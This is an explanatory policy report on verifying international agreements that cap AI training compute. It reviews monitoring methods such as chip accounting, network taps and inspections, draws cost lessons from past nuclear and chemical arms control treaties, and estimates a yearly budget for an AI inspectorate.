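# Financing and political support for verifying AI arms control agreements

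## What verifying an AI agreement means and where diplomacy stands

Verification is the process of gathering information about whether a party to an agreement is complying with it, and judging whether it is. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons depend on verification because a state that limits its own arsenal wants some assurance that its rivals are limiting theirs. An agreement to limit the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) would create the same need, and someone would have to pay for the verification. As of December 2026, no AI agreement with inspections exists. Evidence on what verification would cost, and how much of a burden governments would accept for it, therefore comes from older treaties, theory, and the first public funding and political steps on AI verification in 2025 and 2026.

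### A cap on training runs as an example

Suppose two states agree that nobody under their jurisdiction may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (the number is only an illustration). During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. More operations tend to produce a more capable model, so capping operations roughly limits capability. Training requires compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models.

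Each state needs facts about the other's data centres to know whether the other is keeping to the cap. Monitoring means collecting those facts through inspectors, instruments or intelligence. The rest of verification is judging whether the facts show a violation, which can be contentious. For example, if a state refuses to let inspectors into a site, they have not found an illegal training run, but the other parties may presume there was one, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

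A state can do some monitoring alone, using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence services, which arms controllers call national technical means. These can show where a rival is building data centres and power supply, but very little about the calculations inside. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore regards unilateral methods as of limited use for rules on computation and looks to methods that need the other side's cooperation. The most familiar of these is on-site inspection, in which inspectors visit a site controlled by another state or company, called the host. Inspections can be routine, or they can be challenge inspections, made when somebody suspects a violation. The closest existing model is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses inspections and accounting to check that states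 do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a training cap, inspectors would account for chips instead of uranium.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that declared work is what the party says it is, and confirming that no large undeclared work is under way in known or hidden data centres. The second task is difficult because small amounts of unexplained chip time at several sites can add up to a violation. A site with 20,000 chips, each sustaining 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs 10¹⁹ operations a second and would reach the cap in about 116 days. If inspectors can confirm that nine-tenths of the site's chip time went to permitted work, such as answering users' questions, the remaining tenth would take more than three years to reach the cap. Ten such sites pooling their unexplained tenths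 would reach it in 116 days.

This kind of bookkeeping is called compute accounting. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect this form of evasion because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many locations. Monitoring might then have to cover fairly small data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. They also note that the size of a run is only a proxy for danger. If developers learn to get more from each operation, both states could comply with the cap while the risk it was meant to contain kept growing.

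### Five ways to check the cap

**Declarations and inspections of data centres.** Each state lists its data centres and the number of AI chips in each. Inspectors then visit, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure the counted chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to detect. This method establishes how much compute each state has and where it is, but not what the chips are doing.

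**Metering of power and network traffic.** Inspectors can use power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much computation a data centre has done and compare it with the declared amount. Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, give more detail, because chips training a model together must exchange far more data than chips serving users. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would expose a well-resourced state trying to deceive inspectors. They are more hopeful about restricting traffic than about reading it. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other, but their link to the outside has only enough capacity for text answers, not for taking part in a distributed training run.

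An AI chip could keep a protected log of its own activity for later analysis. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. However, anyone who extracts the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies can make it appear to be somewhere else. A related proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering.

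A verifier can **re-run samples of declared work**. The developer keeps records of a training run, including the code, the data and saved intermediate versions of the model, and the verifier repeats some segments to check whether the results match. No company or army will send its code to a rival's computers, so the re-run has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A cheat might also prepare code and data specifically to pass a partial re-run.

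**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Large training runs involve many people, and some of them will know if the declarations are false. A treaty could give staff a protected and narrowly defined channel for reporting violations, and could let inspectors interview them and look for inconsistencies. Baker and colleagues say nobody knows how well this would work against a determined state. Its success depends on how many accomplices the state has, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

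### What is ready and what is not

The table sets out how far along each method is, in the judgement of Baker and colleagues and of Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness | Work outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Usable at once, given access to sites | Political consent to access; control of chip smuggling |
| Power meters and other sensors | Needs development | Models that link a workload to its power use; sensors; tamper-proof server enclosures |
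| Network taps | Needs development | Suitable devices; methods to match traffic with declared work |
| Mechanisms in chips | Some security features already common, but not proof against a hostile state | Openly vetted designs; adoption by chip makers |
| Re-running samples | Needs development | Small trusted data centres; tests for doctored code and data |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Protection of staff from retaliation |

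The researchers largely agree on the engineering but differ on how soon agreements could be verified. Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many AI agreements even in the very near term, because generous physical access can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Much of the difference comes from their assumptions. Scher and Thiergart assume that key decision-makers are committed to making the agreement work. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes and that a treaty will have to cover those uses too. Verification in the near term would therefore depend on host states granting generous physical access, and an agreement signed in 2027 would have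 to rely on human inspectors and informants.

These estimates date from 2024 and 2025, but the general picture has not changed much. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) sorts the options into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It still describes the mechanisms as unevenly mature and in need of further research and testing.

### Three separate bills

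Discussions of what verification "costs" easily mix up three kinds of expense, which fall due at different times and on different people.

The research needs funding before any treaty exists. The money would pay for the outstanding work in the table, pilot projects and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a proposed system to find flaws before a cheat can exploit them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version of the FlexHEG device would take less than two years to design and test before anyone could fit it to existing chips, while most other methods need years of research. If nobody has funded this work by the time a political opening arrives, negotiators will have only the intrusive methods to offer. Baker and colleagues name government AI safety institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as possible funders.

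Running costs begin when the agreement takes effect. They include inspectors' salaries and travel, the upkeep of cameras and sensors, the analysis of what they record and the operation of the trusted data centre. The initial outlay is also large. Harack and colleagues describe one scheme that would require new single-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a mutually verified facility to process the results. A treaty would have to specify whether the inspectorate or the data centres' owners pay for that equipment.

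Verification places burdens on the host that an inspectorate's budget does not include. Inspections interrupt work, limits on connections between chips make a data centre less flexible, and owners may need to replace chips that are too insecure to monitor. The greatest burden is probably the risk of exposing secrets. Model weights, training data and code are worth stealing, and an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal information that a rival can exploit. Specialists call this the transparency-security trade-off, and Harack and colleagues consider it the central political obstacle for some AI agreements.

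For that reason, a government's willingness to pay for verification means the most it would give up, in money, secrets and freedom of action, to have a given level of verification. Spending on research can reduce how much the host has to reveal, because a sealed device that reports only "within the cap" or "over the cap" exposes less than a team of foreign engineers walking through the building. A government that saves on research will have to reveal more secrets later, or will decide that this is too much to give up and refuse the treaty.

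### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

An agreement on the most advanced AI would be of little use without the United States and China. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November.

The Washington summit produced two steps on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence" or SI. The White House announced a US-China dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The Chinese State Council confirmed both in almost identical words, but used "AI" instead of "SI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to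 "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel carries only what a government decides to report, and it gives the other government no way to check the report or notice that an incident went unreported.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised expectations slightly before the Shenzhen meeting. ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

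The American and Chinese accounts of the 19 November meeting do not match very well. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition". On the same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention guardrails.

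The most concrete item came a day later, when Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Neither outcome, as the two governments have described it, includes inspections, declarations of compute or any other verification arrangement. The military pledge would also be among the hardest commitments to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. They rate rules on data centres, which neither summit addressed, as far more verifiable.

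Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), analysts said after the September summit that modest steps were possible but substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes joint action very difficult. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the known unfinished business is tariffs.

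## How past treaties arranged verification and what it cost

For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, which it regarded as espionage. The United States could accept this because it trusted its satellites. In 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and let each country inspect the other's missile bases. Other treaties assign inspections to an international body. Verification arrangements differ in who inspects, how close the inspectors get and how long they stay, and these differences explain much of the variation in cost.

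### Who inspects whom

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 99 verification mechanisms from about thirty arms control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, April 2026) uses it to compare types of inspector. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In multilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other under 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects them under 26%, and an outside body does so under the remaining 21%.

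Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari offer a practical explanation in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* Two states can organise visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. International inspectors also use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of party-on-party inspectors. They are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the database.

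There are only thirteen cases, and all these percentages count treaty provisions rather than visits or money, so one treaty with many provisions can weigh heavily. The pattern for two-party treaties is still very strong, and an AI agreement between the United States and China alone would probably start from the INF Treaty's model.

### Rivals inspecting each other

INF verification began with each side giving the other a list of the sites that held missiles or equipment covered by the treaty, and how much was at each. Inspectors then had 60 days to check the lists by visiting 133 Soviet bases and 31 American ones, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). They also watched the host launch, explode, burn or cut up its missiles, and could return to a base for a close-out inspection once it was empty.

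Each side also had a quota of short-notice visits to declared sites, and gave about nine hours' warning of which base its inspectors had chosen. The quota was 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185 over the thirteen years of inspections.

Occasional visits were not enough to verify the INF Treaty's ban on the SS-20 missile at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. A factory there had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, which remained legal. Both missiles left the plant in similar canisters and railway cars. One of the few differences between them was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

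The two governments agreed on continuous portal monitoring. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant, watch its gates day and night and patrol its perimeter, but they could not go inside. They could measure and weigh any railway car big enough to carry a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. From early 1990 they also had CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the second stage through the closed canister. Soviet officials feared that it would also reveal secrets of the SS-25, and its installation led to a serious dispute, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

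CargoScan cost about $40 million, including research and development. The Soviet Union used no such device at Magna and relied on visual inspection. It also sent many of its inspectors to the United States on the commercial airline Aeroflot, which saved money but reduced the surprise somewhat. The two countries had broadly the same rights under the treaty but chose to spend very different amounts on using them.

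According to the Federation of American Scientists, American inspectors carried out 452 INF inspections, not counting their permanent presence at Votkinsk, and American escorts accompanied 270 visiting teams. Harahan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the US On-Site Inspection Agency, which did this work, grew to 760 people between 1991 and 1994 as further treaties followed.

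The most important of those treaties was the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which applied the same methods to long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. In 1990, with the text still under negotiation, the Congressional Budget Office expected the following in each country every year:

- 25 to 35 short-notice inspections
- 10 to 15 checks on how missiles and bombers were loaded
- 10 to 20 visits to suspect sites
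- permanent monitoring at four or five factories.

Negotiators eventually settled on one permanently monitored factory in each country, according to *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass, 1996). For the Americans, this meant staying on at Votkinsk, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

Mutual inspection is vulnerable because either rival can end it. Russia announced it would no longer take part in verification under New START, the latest treaty in the series, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023).

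### A standing inspectorate for civilian industry

IAEA safeguards apply to a large industry whose activity is mostly lawful. A state with a safeguards agreement reports its nuclear material, and inspectors visit to check the reports against the material on site. Between visits, the agency relies on cameras, seals and data sent from the site. It can also request "complementary access", which gets inspectors into a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two hours. The agency used complementary access 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

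In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The figures for 2018 were almost the same, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards has kept growing.

The number of inspectors is a poor measure of inspection effort, because inspectors do not spend all their time at nuclear sites. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a figure of 350 in its headline. The IAEA reports days in the field, which totaled over 14,000 in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. With 350 inspectors, that would be about 40 days each.

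The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, out of an operating budget of €436.1 million. The verification allotment excludes voluntary contributions and the agency's general administration. Divided by recent activity, it comes to roughly €57,000 per verification activity, €130,000 per site or €12,000 per day in the field. These are system-wide averages, since the money also pays for equipment and analysis.

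The IAEA's budget for nuclear verification worldwide is small compared with the industry it covers. A single 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time and selling its electricity at an assumed €50 per megawatt-hour would earn about €394 million a year, more than twice that budget.

According to Krass, in the mid-1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency spent about 60% of its safeguards budget on Germany and Japan, and at least 85% on countries that posed virtually no risk of building a bomb. The agency could not openly treat some states as more suspect than others, so it allocated inspections by the quantity of nuclear material each held. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it routinely inspected Iraq's declared facilities and found nothing wrong. Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme for more than ten years, which came to light only after the war. The agency gained its rights of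 complementary access after that failure.

### Watching destruction and sampling an industry

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch states destroy their declared chemical weapons and visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is making new ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the inspectorate at about 100 people.

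Inspectors who verify the destruction of chemical weapons stay for long periods at a few sites. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for an earlier chemical weapons agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed for inspectors to be continuously present at each of eight American destruction sites. Industry inspections are short visits to a small share of a very large number of plants. The office noted that tens of thousands of plants worldwide could make chemical agents, and that visiting even 1% to 10% of them each year would be a substantial programme.

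The OPCW inspects a sample of sites chosen by a weighted lottery, which is designed so that other states' suspicions don't affect the selection. A government that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, but the host may use "managed access" to restrict what the inspectors see.

Chemical companies' worries about their trade secrets affected the inspection equipment. Krass describes work on a portable chemical analyser that would recognise banned agents but not most legitimate chemicals. The data would stay at the plant when the inspectors left. Most of the research was going into these protective features, which added substantially to the instrument's cost. Designers of AI verification face much the same task when they try to build a device that reports only whether a data centre is within its cap.

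In 1996 Krass cited a forecast that the OPCW would need $150 million to $250 million a year. Estimates of the cost of a single inspection ranged from $10,000 to $500,000, depending on the plant and the type of inspection, and American chemical companies together might bear about $5 million a year. Destroying the weapons was far more expensive. The estimate for the American stockpile rose from $1.7 billion in 1985 to more than $10 billion by 1994, or about $1 billion a year. The forecast for the OPCW's worldwide work was 15% to 25% of what the United States alone was due to spend each year on destruction.

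### A network of sensors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) relies mainly on instruments. Its monitoring system has 337 facilities, and it uses four methods:

- seismic sensors detect vibrations in the ground
- hydroacoustic sensors detect sound in the oceans
- infrasound sensors detect very low-frequency sound in the air
- radionuclide stations detect radioactive traces.

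The data go to an international centre, which shares them with member states. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, but it has not entered into force, so no state can yet demand one.

Krass reports preliminary estimates from the mid-1990s of about $100 million to set up the system and $60 million to $80 million a year to run it. The older Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States would not ratify it without a way to measure Soviet tests on site. It chose a method called CORRTEX, which measures how fast the explosion crushes a cable buried near the bomb. That speed indicates the size of the blast.

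Each CORRTEX measurement required a team at the test site for perhaps ten weeks beforehand. The Congressional Budget Office, assuming two to six monitored Soviet tests, expected the test treaties to cost the United States $50 million to $100 million a year, about the same as the forecast for running the entire global network. CORRTEX estimated yield with a margin of error of about 30%, against 50% for distant seismic stations, and Krass found no military advantage the Soviet Union could have gained from the difference.

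Sensors are good value for detecting nuclear explosions because they can pick up the signals from thousands of kilometres away. An AI training run emits no such signals, so a comparable network for AI would have to rely on indirect evidence such as electricity use and chip sales.

Monitoring was also a minor part of what the test ban would cost the United States. The Department of Energy planned to spend $3.6 billion to $4.0 billion a year keeping American warheads reliable without testing them. Krass calculates that this was at least 50 times the cost of monitoring. Some of that spending would have continued without a ban.

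### The 1990 estimate and what followed

The Congressional Budget Office study is unusual because it priced several verification systems before most of them existed. It estimated that five accords then pending would cost the United States a one-time $0.6 billion to $3.0 billion, plus $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion a year, in 1990 dollars. American consumer prices are now about two and a half times as high as they were then.

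The estimate included the cost of complying as well as checking, such as destroying missiles and closing some bases. Eliminating American equipment accounted for $260 million to $1,090 million of START's one-time costs. The table compares the estimates with later figures, most of which Krass collected.

| Agreement | One-time costs, 1990 estimate | Yearly costs, 1990 estimate | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
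| START | $410–1,830 million | $100–390 million | About $51 million a year for verification alone (1992 estimate) |
| Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) | $105–780 million | $25–100 million | About $134 million in total for 1992–94, including a projection for 1994 |
| Two nuclear testing treaties | $85–200 million | $50–100 million | About $4 million a year to stay on standby, because both countries had stopped testing |
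| US-Soviet chemical weapons agreement | $45–220 million | $15–70 million | $165 million spent in 1989–93; about $120 million a year projected for 1994–99 |
| **Total** | **$645–3,030 million** | **$190–660 million** | |

The INF Treaty was already in force in 1990, so it gives the best test of the office's cost estimates. The office expected inspections of Soviet bases to cost $1 million to $2 million a year. A year later GAO, the audit agency of Congress, estimated that they would cost $7.5 million in total from 1991 to 2001, or about $60,000 per inspection. For permanent monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna, the office forecast $30 million to $50 million a year, and GAO's figure was $12.4 million.

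Part of the gap comes from differences in accounting. The Congressional Budget Office tried to count every cost, including soldiers' time, as if the government had hired a private firm. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) found that agencies did not always record treaty costs separately, and that their figures left out the salaries of full-time military staff and of everyone on temporary duty. Inspections probably did cost less than expected, but by a smaller margin than these comparisons suggest.

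In other cases, the amount of work itself fell. START ended up with far fewer permanently monitored factories than the office had assumed. Under the CFE treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, the United States shared inspection teams with its allies. It also found that inspectors only needed to be there when the destruction of a batch of weapons began and ended. They recorded the tanks' serial numbers on the first visit and checked them against the wreckage on the second.

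By contrast, the projected costs of the chemical weapons agreement exceeded the top of the 1990 range. The later figure includes some aid to Russia and preparations for the OPCW, so the two are not strictly comparable. About 60% of the money spent up to 1993 went on research and development.

In March 1991 the US Defense Department estimated that it would need about $1.4 billion for five treaties over fiscal years 1991 to 1993, according to GAO's *Arms Control* (1992).

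None of these totals includes satellites. The Congressional Budget Office thought that one KH-11 imaging satellite might cost about $1.5 billion, but it doubted that the treaties would require many more, since the United States already collected most of the information for other reasons. Krass calculates that counting one-tenth of the budgets of the main US satellite and signals agencies as arms control would add about $1 billion a year. This would roughly double his estimate of all other US spending on arms control and non-proliferation, which included $400 million a year to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons.

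Even so, the costs were modest beside military spending. Krass's total, excluding satellites, was less than half of one per cent of a US military budget of $260 billion. The Congressional Budget Office expected the five accords to save at least $9 billion a year by allowing smaller forces, against running costs of at most $0.7 billion. It acknowledged that some of those cuts might have happened anyway as the Soviet threat faded, and that costs could exceed savings in the first year or two. Estimated annual savings from the INF Treaty ranged from about $0.2 billion in GAO's early figures to as much as $1.1 billion in the budget office's. Both are well above the $35 million to $75 million a year that the office expected the treaty to cost once the missiles were gone.

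Destroying missiles saved the cost of their crews and upkeep, and it gave up no revenue. An AI agreement might not pay for itself in this way. A cap on training runs could reduce some spending on chips, but it would also cost developers revenue they expect to earn.

### What drives the cost

**The number of sites** is the simplest factor in cost. The Congressional Budget Office reasoned that the world had three to five times as many chemical factories as the United States and the Soviet Union combined, so a global convention might cost three to five times as much to verify as the agreement between the two. Costs rise less steeply with the number of sites if inspectors visit only a sample or combine visits. The office assumed that a team travelling abroad under START or CFE might carry out two to four inspections per trip.

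The length of stay affects cost more than the number of visits. The office priced military inspectors at $250 a day and private contractors at $500, and it counted twice the time on site to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. Ten military inspectors on a seven-day visit to a Soviet base therefore cost $35,000, plus $12,000 to $80,000 for transport. At the Votkinsk factory, a three-week shift of 30 people cost $600,000 to $700,000, plus $45,000 to $80,000 for transport, and the site needed about 15 shifts a year. Monitoring this one factory cost $10 million to $12 million a year, enough to pay for more than 80 short visits even at the highest price.

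**Equipment** shifts spending to the start. The test ban network required a large investment before it could detect anything, and CargoScan cost about as much as three or four years of shifts at Votkinsk. Remote sites also raise costs. According to the Federation of American Scientists, American officials had to buy, list, pack and ship every item the Votkinsk team needed, get it through a checkpoint in Moscow and then transport it into the interior.

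The host country's preparations for inspections are the easiest cost to overlook. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States would generally pay more each year to be inspected than to inspect others.

| Yearly cost to the United States (1990 dollars) | Hosting Soviet inspectors | Inspecting Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|
| INF short-notice inspections | $1–10 million | $1–2 million |
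| INF permanent monitoring | $20–30 million | $10–20 million |
| START short-notice inspections | $5–50 million | $2–5 million |
| START suspect-site inspections | $1–100 million | $1–2 million |
| START permanent monitoring | $55–135 million | $25–75 million |

A host has to provide escorts and interpreters, rehearse visits and cover equipment that the inspectors have no right to see. It may also have to stop work. The office estimated the cost of disruption at a factory at $100,000 to $5 million, which helps explain the very wide range of cost estimates for suspect-site inspections.

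The most expensive preparation for Soviet inspectors at the Magna plant was securing communications around it so that they could not gather intelligence unrelated to missiles. This reportedly cost about $100 million. The American government also built the inspectors a housing complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court for $1.6 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

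## What verifying an AI agreement would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) could estimate the cost of missile inspections because the treaties under negotiation specified the number and length of visits. Governments have no such text for AI, and nobody appears to have published a full costing. The available figures are one estimate inferred from the budgets of existing international bodies, and prices for individual pieces of equipment, mostly from researchers who want governments to adopt it. Together, these figures suggest a yearly budget of about $130 million to $2.1 billion, depending mostly on the number of data centres.

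### An estimate from other organisations' budgets

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) sorts 20 international organisations into six groups by function and uses their yearly budgets to infer what an AI body doing similar work might cost.

| Function of the AI body | Estimated yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million |
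| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million |
| Managing systemic risk and responding to crises | $100 million–1 billion |
| Joint research | $1–10 billion |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion |

Verification belongs under enforcing standards, and the IAEA's nuclear verification budget of €171.4 million falls well inside the range for that category. But each range spans a factor of ten, so Curl's method can only give an order of magnitude. The method also assumes that AI inspections would resemble the work of existing bodies, whose budgets Curl calls imperfect proxies. Many companies, research groups and governments develop AI, whereas only a few countries build nuclear weapons. Rules aimed only at the most capable models would cover around 40 companies.

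Curl doubts that money is the main obstacle. A country that can set standards and export controls with a few allies has little reason to give even a well-funded international inspectorate authority over its AI industry.

### Prices for individual methods

**Locating chips** is probably the cheapest form of monitoring. Software can do this by timing chips' replies to distant servers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that this would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The cost is low because the chips can already communicate. Mulligan (2025) writes in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia would only need to issue a software update, and that fewer than 500 servers, which could be rented, would give good accuracy worldwide.

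Verification also requires staff to act on the results. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to add security mechanisms to the AI chip supply chain, possibly including location trackers or on-site audits. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the responsible agency would need ten more staff at an average of $240,000 a year each, or $12 million over 2026–2031. The estimate excludes what companies would spend on the mechanisms, because US budget rules do not count export licence conditions as a mandate on industry. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require an analysis of that cost.

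**Network taps** at the edge of a data centre are also cheap. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated their price from the traffic they would have to handle. A group of 256 chips answering users produces about 385,000 tokens (fragments of text) a second. At 250 bytes per token, that is 0.77 gigabits a second, so a data centre with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits a second. Cankaya multiplied this by 100 to allow for other traffic. Handling it would take about 150 processors at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. This would add around 0.01% to the cost of a data centre like Colossus 1, which Elon Musk's company xAI built for about $9.3 billion.

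These costs cover only materials, not design, installation, security vetting or repairs. Cankaya acknowledges that the real mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre is an open question.

Taps inside the building cost far more, because chips exchange much more data with each other than with the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping connections to storage would cost 0.3–0.5% as much as the data centre itself, and tapping optical connections between chips would cost 0.2–1.5%. Together, that would be between $47 million and $186 million for a $9.3 billion site. Some chips in the same rack communicate over copper cables, which are harder to tap than optical fibre. Cankaya expects any method for tapping copper to be expensive and to need at least a year before manufacturing could start.

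**Enclosures and sensors** are necessary because a cheat could try to send data past the taps by radio, by sound or through power cables and cooling pipes. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes a metal enclosure around every eight racks, with jammers, filters and sensors. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per enclosure, or about 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks. This estimate comes from a three-week research project and assumes mass production. Its biggest uncertainty is the cost of the power filters, which manufacturers now make mostly by hand and to order.

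Developers of all these devices also need AI hardware to test them on. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, gives prices in a 2026 report on automated AI research. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a rack-scale system more than $3 million. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The yearly budget below excludes these costs because they are for research.

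### A yearly budget for an inspectorate

A simple way to estimate the running costs is to multiply the number of sites by the number of inspectors per site and the cost per inspector, then add the cost of headquarters and of equipment spread over its working life. The inputs in the first two columns are all assumptions. The third column shows where a source gives a better figure.

| Input | Low case | High case | Evidence |
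|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 50 | 200 | None; depends on the treaty |
| Inspectors per site | 2 | 10 | None; depends on the treaty |
| Yearly cost per inspector | $300,000 | $300,000 | CBO: $240,000 for an export control official, without foreign postings |
| Equipment per site, lasting four years | $2 million | $2 million | Cankaya and MIRI: $0.9 million to $25 million |
| Headquarters staff | 200 | 500 | None |
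| Yearly cost per headquarters employee | $250,000 | $250,000 | IFP: about $456,000 |

The headquarters figure comes from IFP's proposal to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, 184 staff and $84 million a year. It is higher than CBO's figure because it covers a technical agency's whole budget, not just pay.

The range for equipment also assumes that a site has 20,000 chips. MIRI's price of $4 million for a rack of 72 chips and the cost of Colossus 1 both work out at roughly $50,000 per chip, so such a site would cost about $1 billion. Taps at the edge, taps inside and enclosures would together add between 0.6% and 2.5% to that cost, or $6 million to $25 million. The revised low case includes only taps at the edge, at the full $885,000 per site, although a site of this size would need fewer of them. The revised high case includes all three kinds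 of equipment at the highest price.

| Yearly cost ($ million) | Low, as assumed | High, as assumed | Low, revised | High, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 30 | 600 | 30 | 600 |
| Equipment | 25 | 100 | 11 | 1,250 |
| Headquarters | 50 | 125 | 91 | 228 |
| **Total** | **105** | **825** | **132** | **2,078** |

The number of sites affects the cost most in both versions. Cutting it from 200 to 50 would save $525 million in the original high case and about $1.4 billion in the revised one. In the original, cutting the number of inspectors per site from ten to two would save almost as much, $480 million. In the revised version, the choice of equipment matters more than the number of inspectors, and tapping only the edge of each site would save $1.2 billion. A smaller headquarters would save little in either version.

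The number of sites is also the input negotiators can change most easily, because they choose how large a data centre must be before inspectors visit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters. Addressing Scher and Thiergart's concern about training runs spread over many locations would lower the threshold to perhaps 5,000 chips. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It give a much lower threshold, equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were released in 2022 and fit in two ordinary servers. With a threshold that low, stationing staff permanently at most sites would be unaffordable, and the treaty would have to rely on chip tracking and occasional visits.

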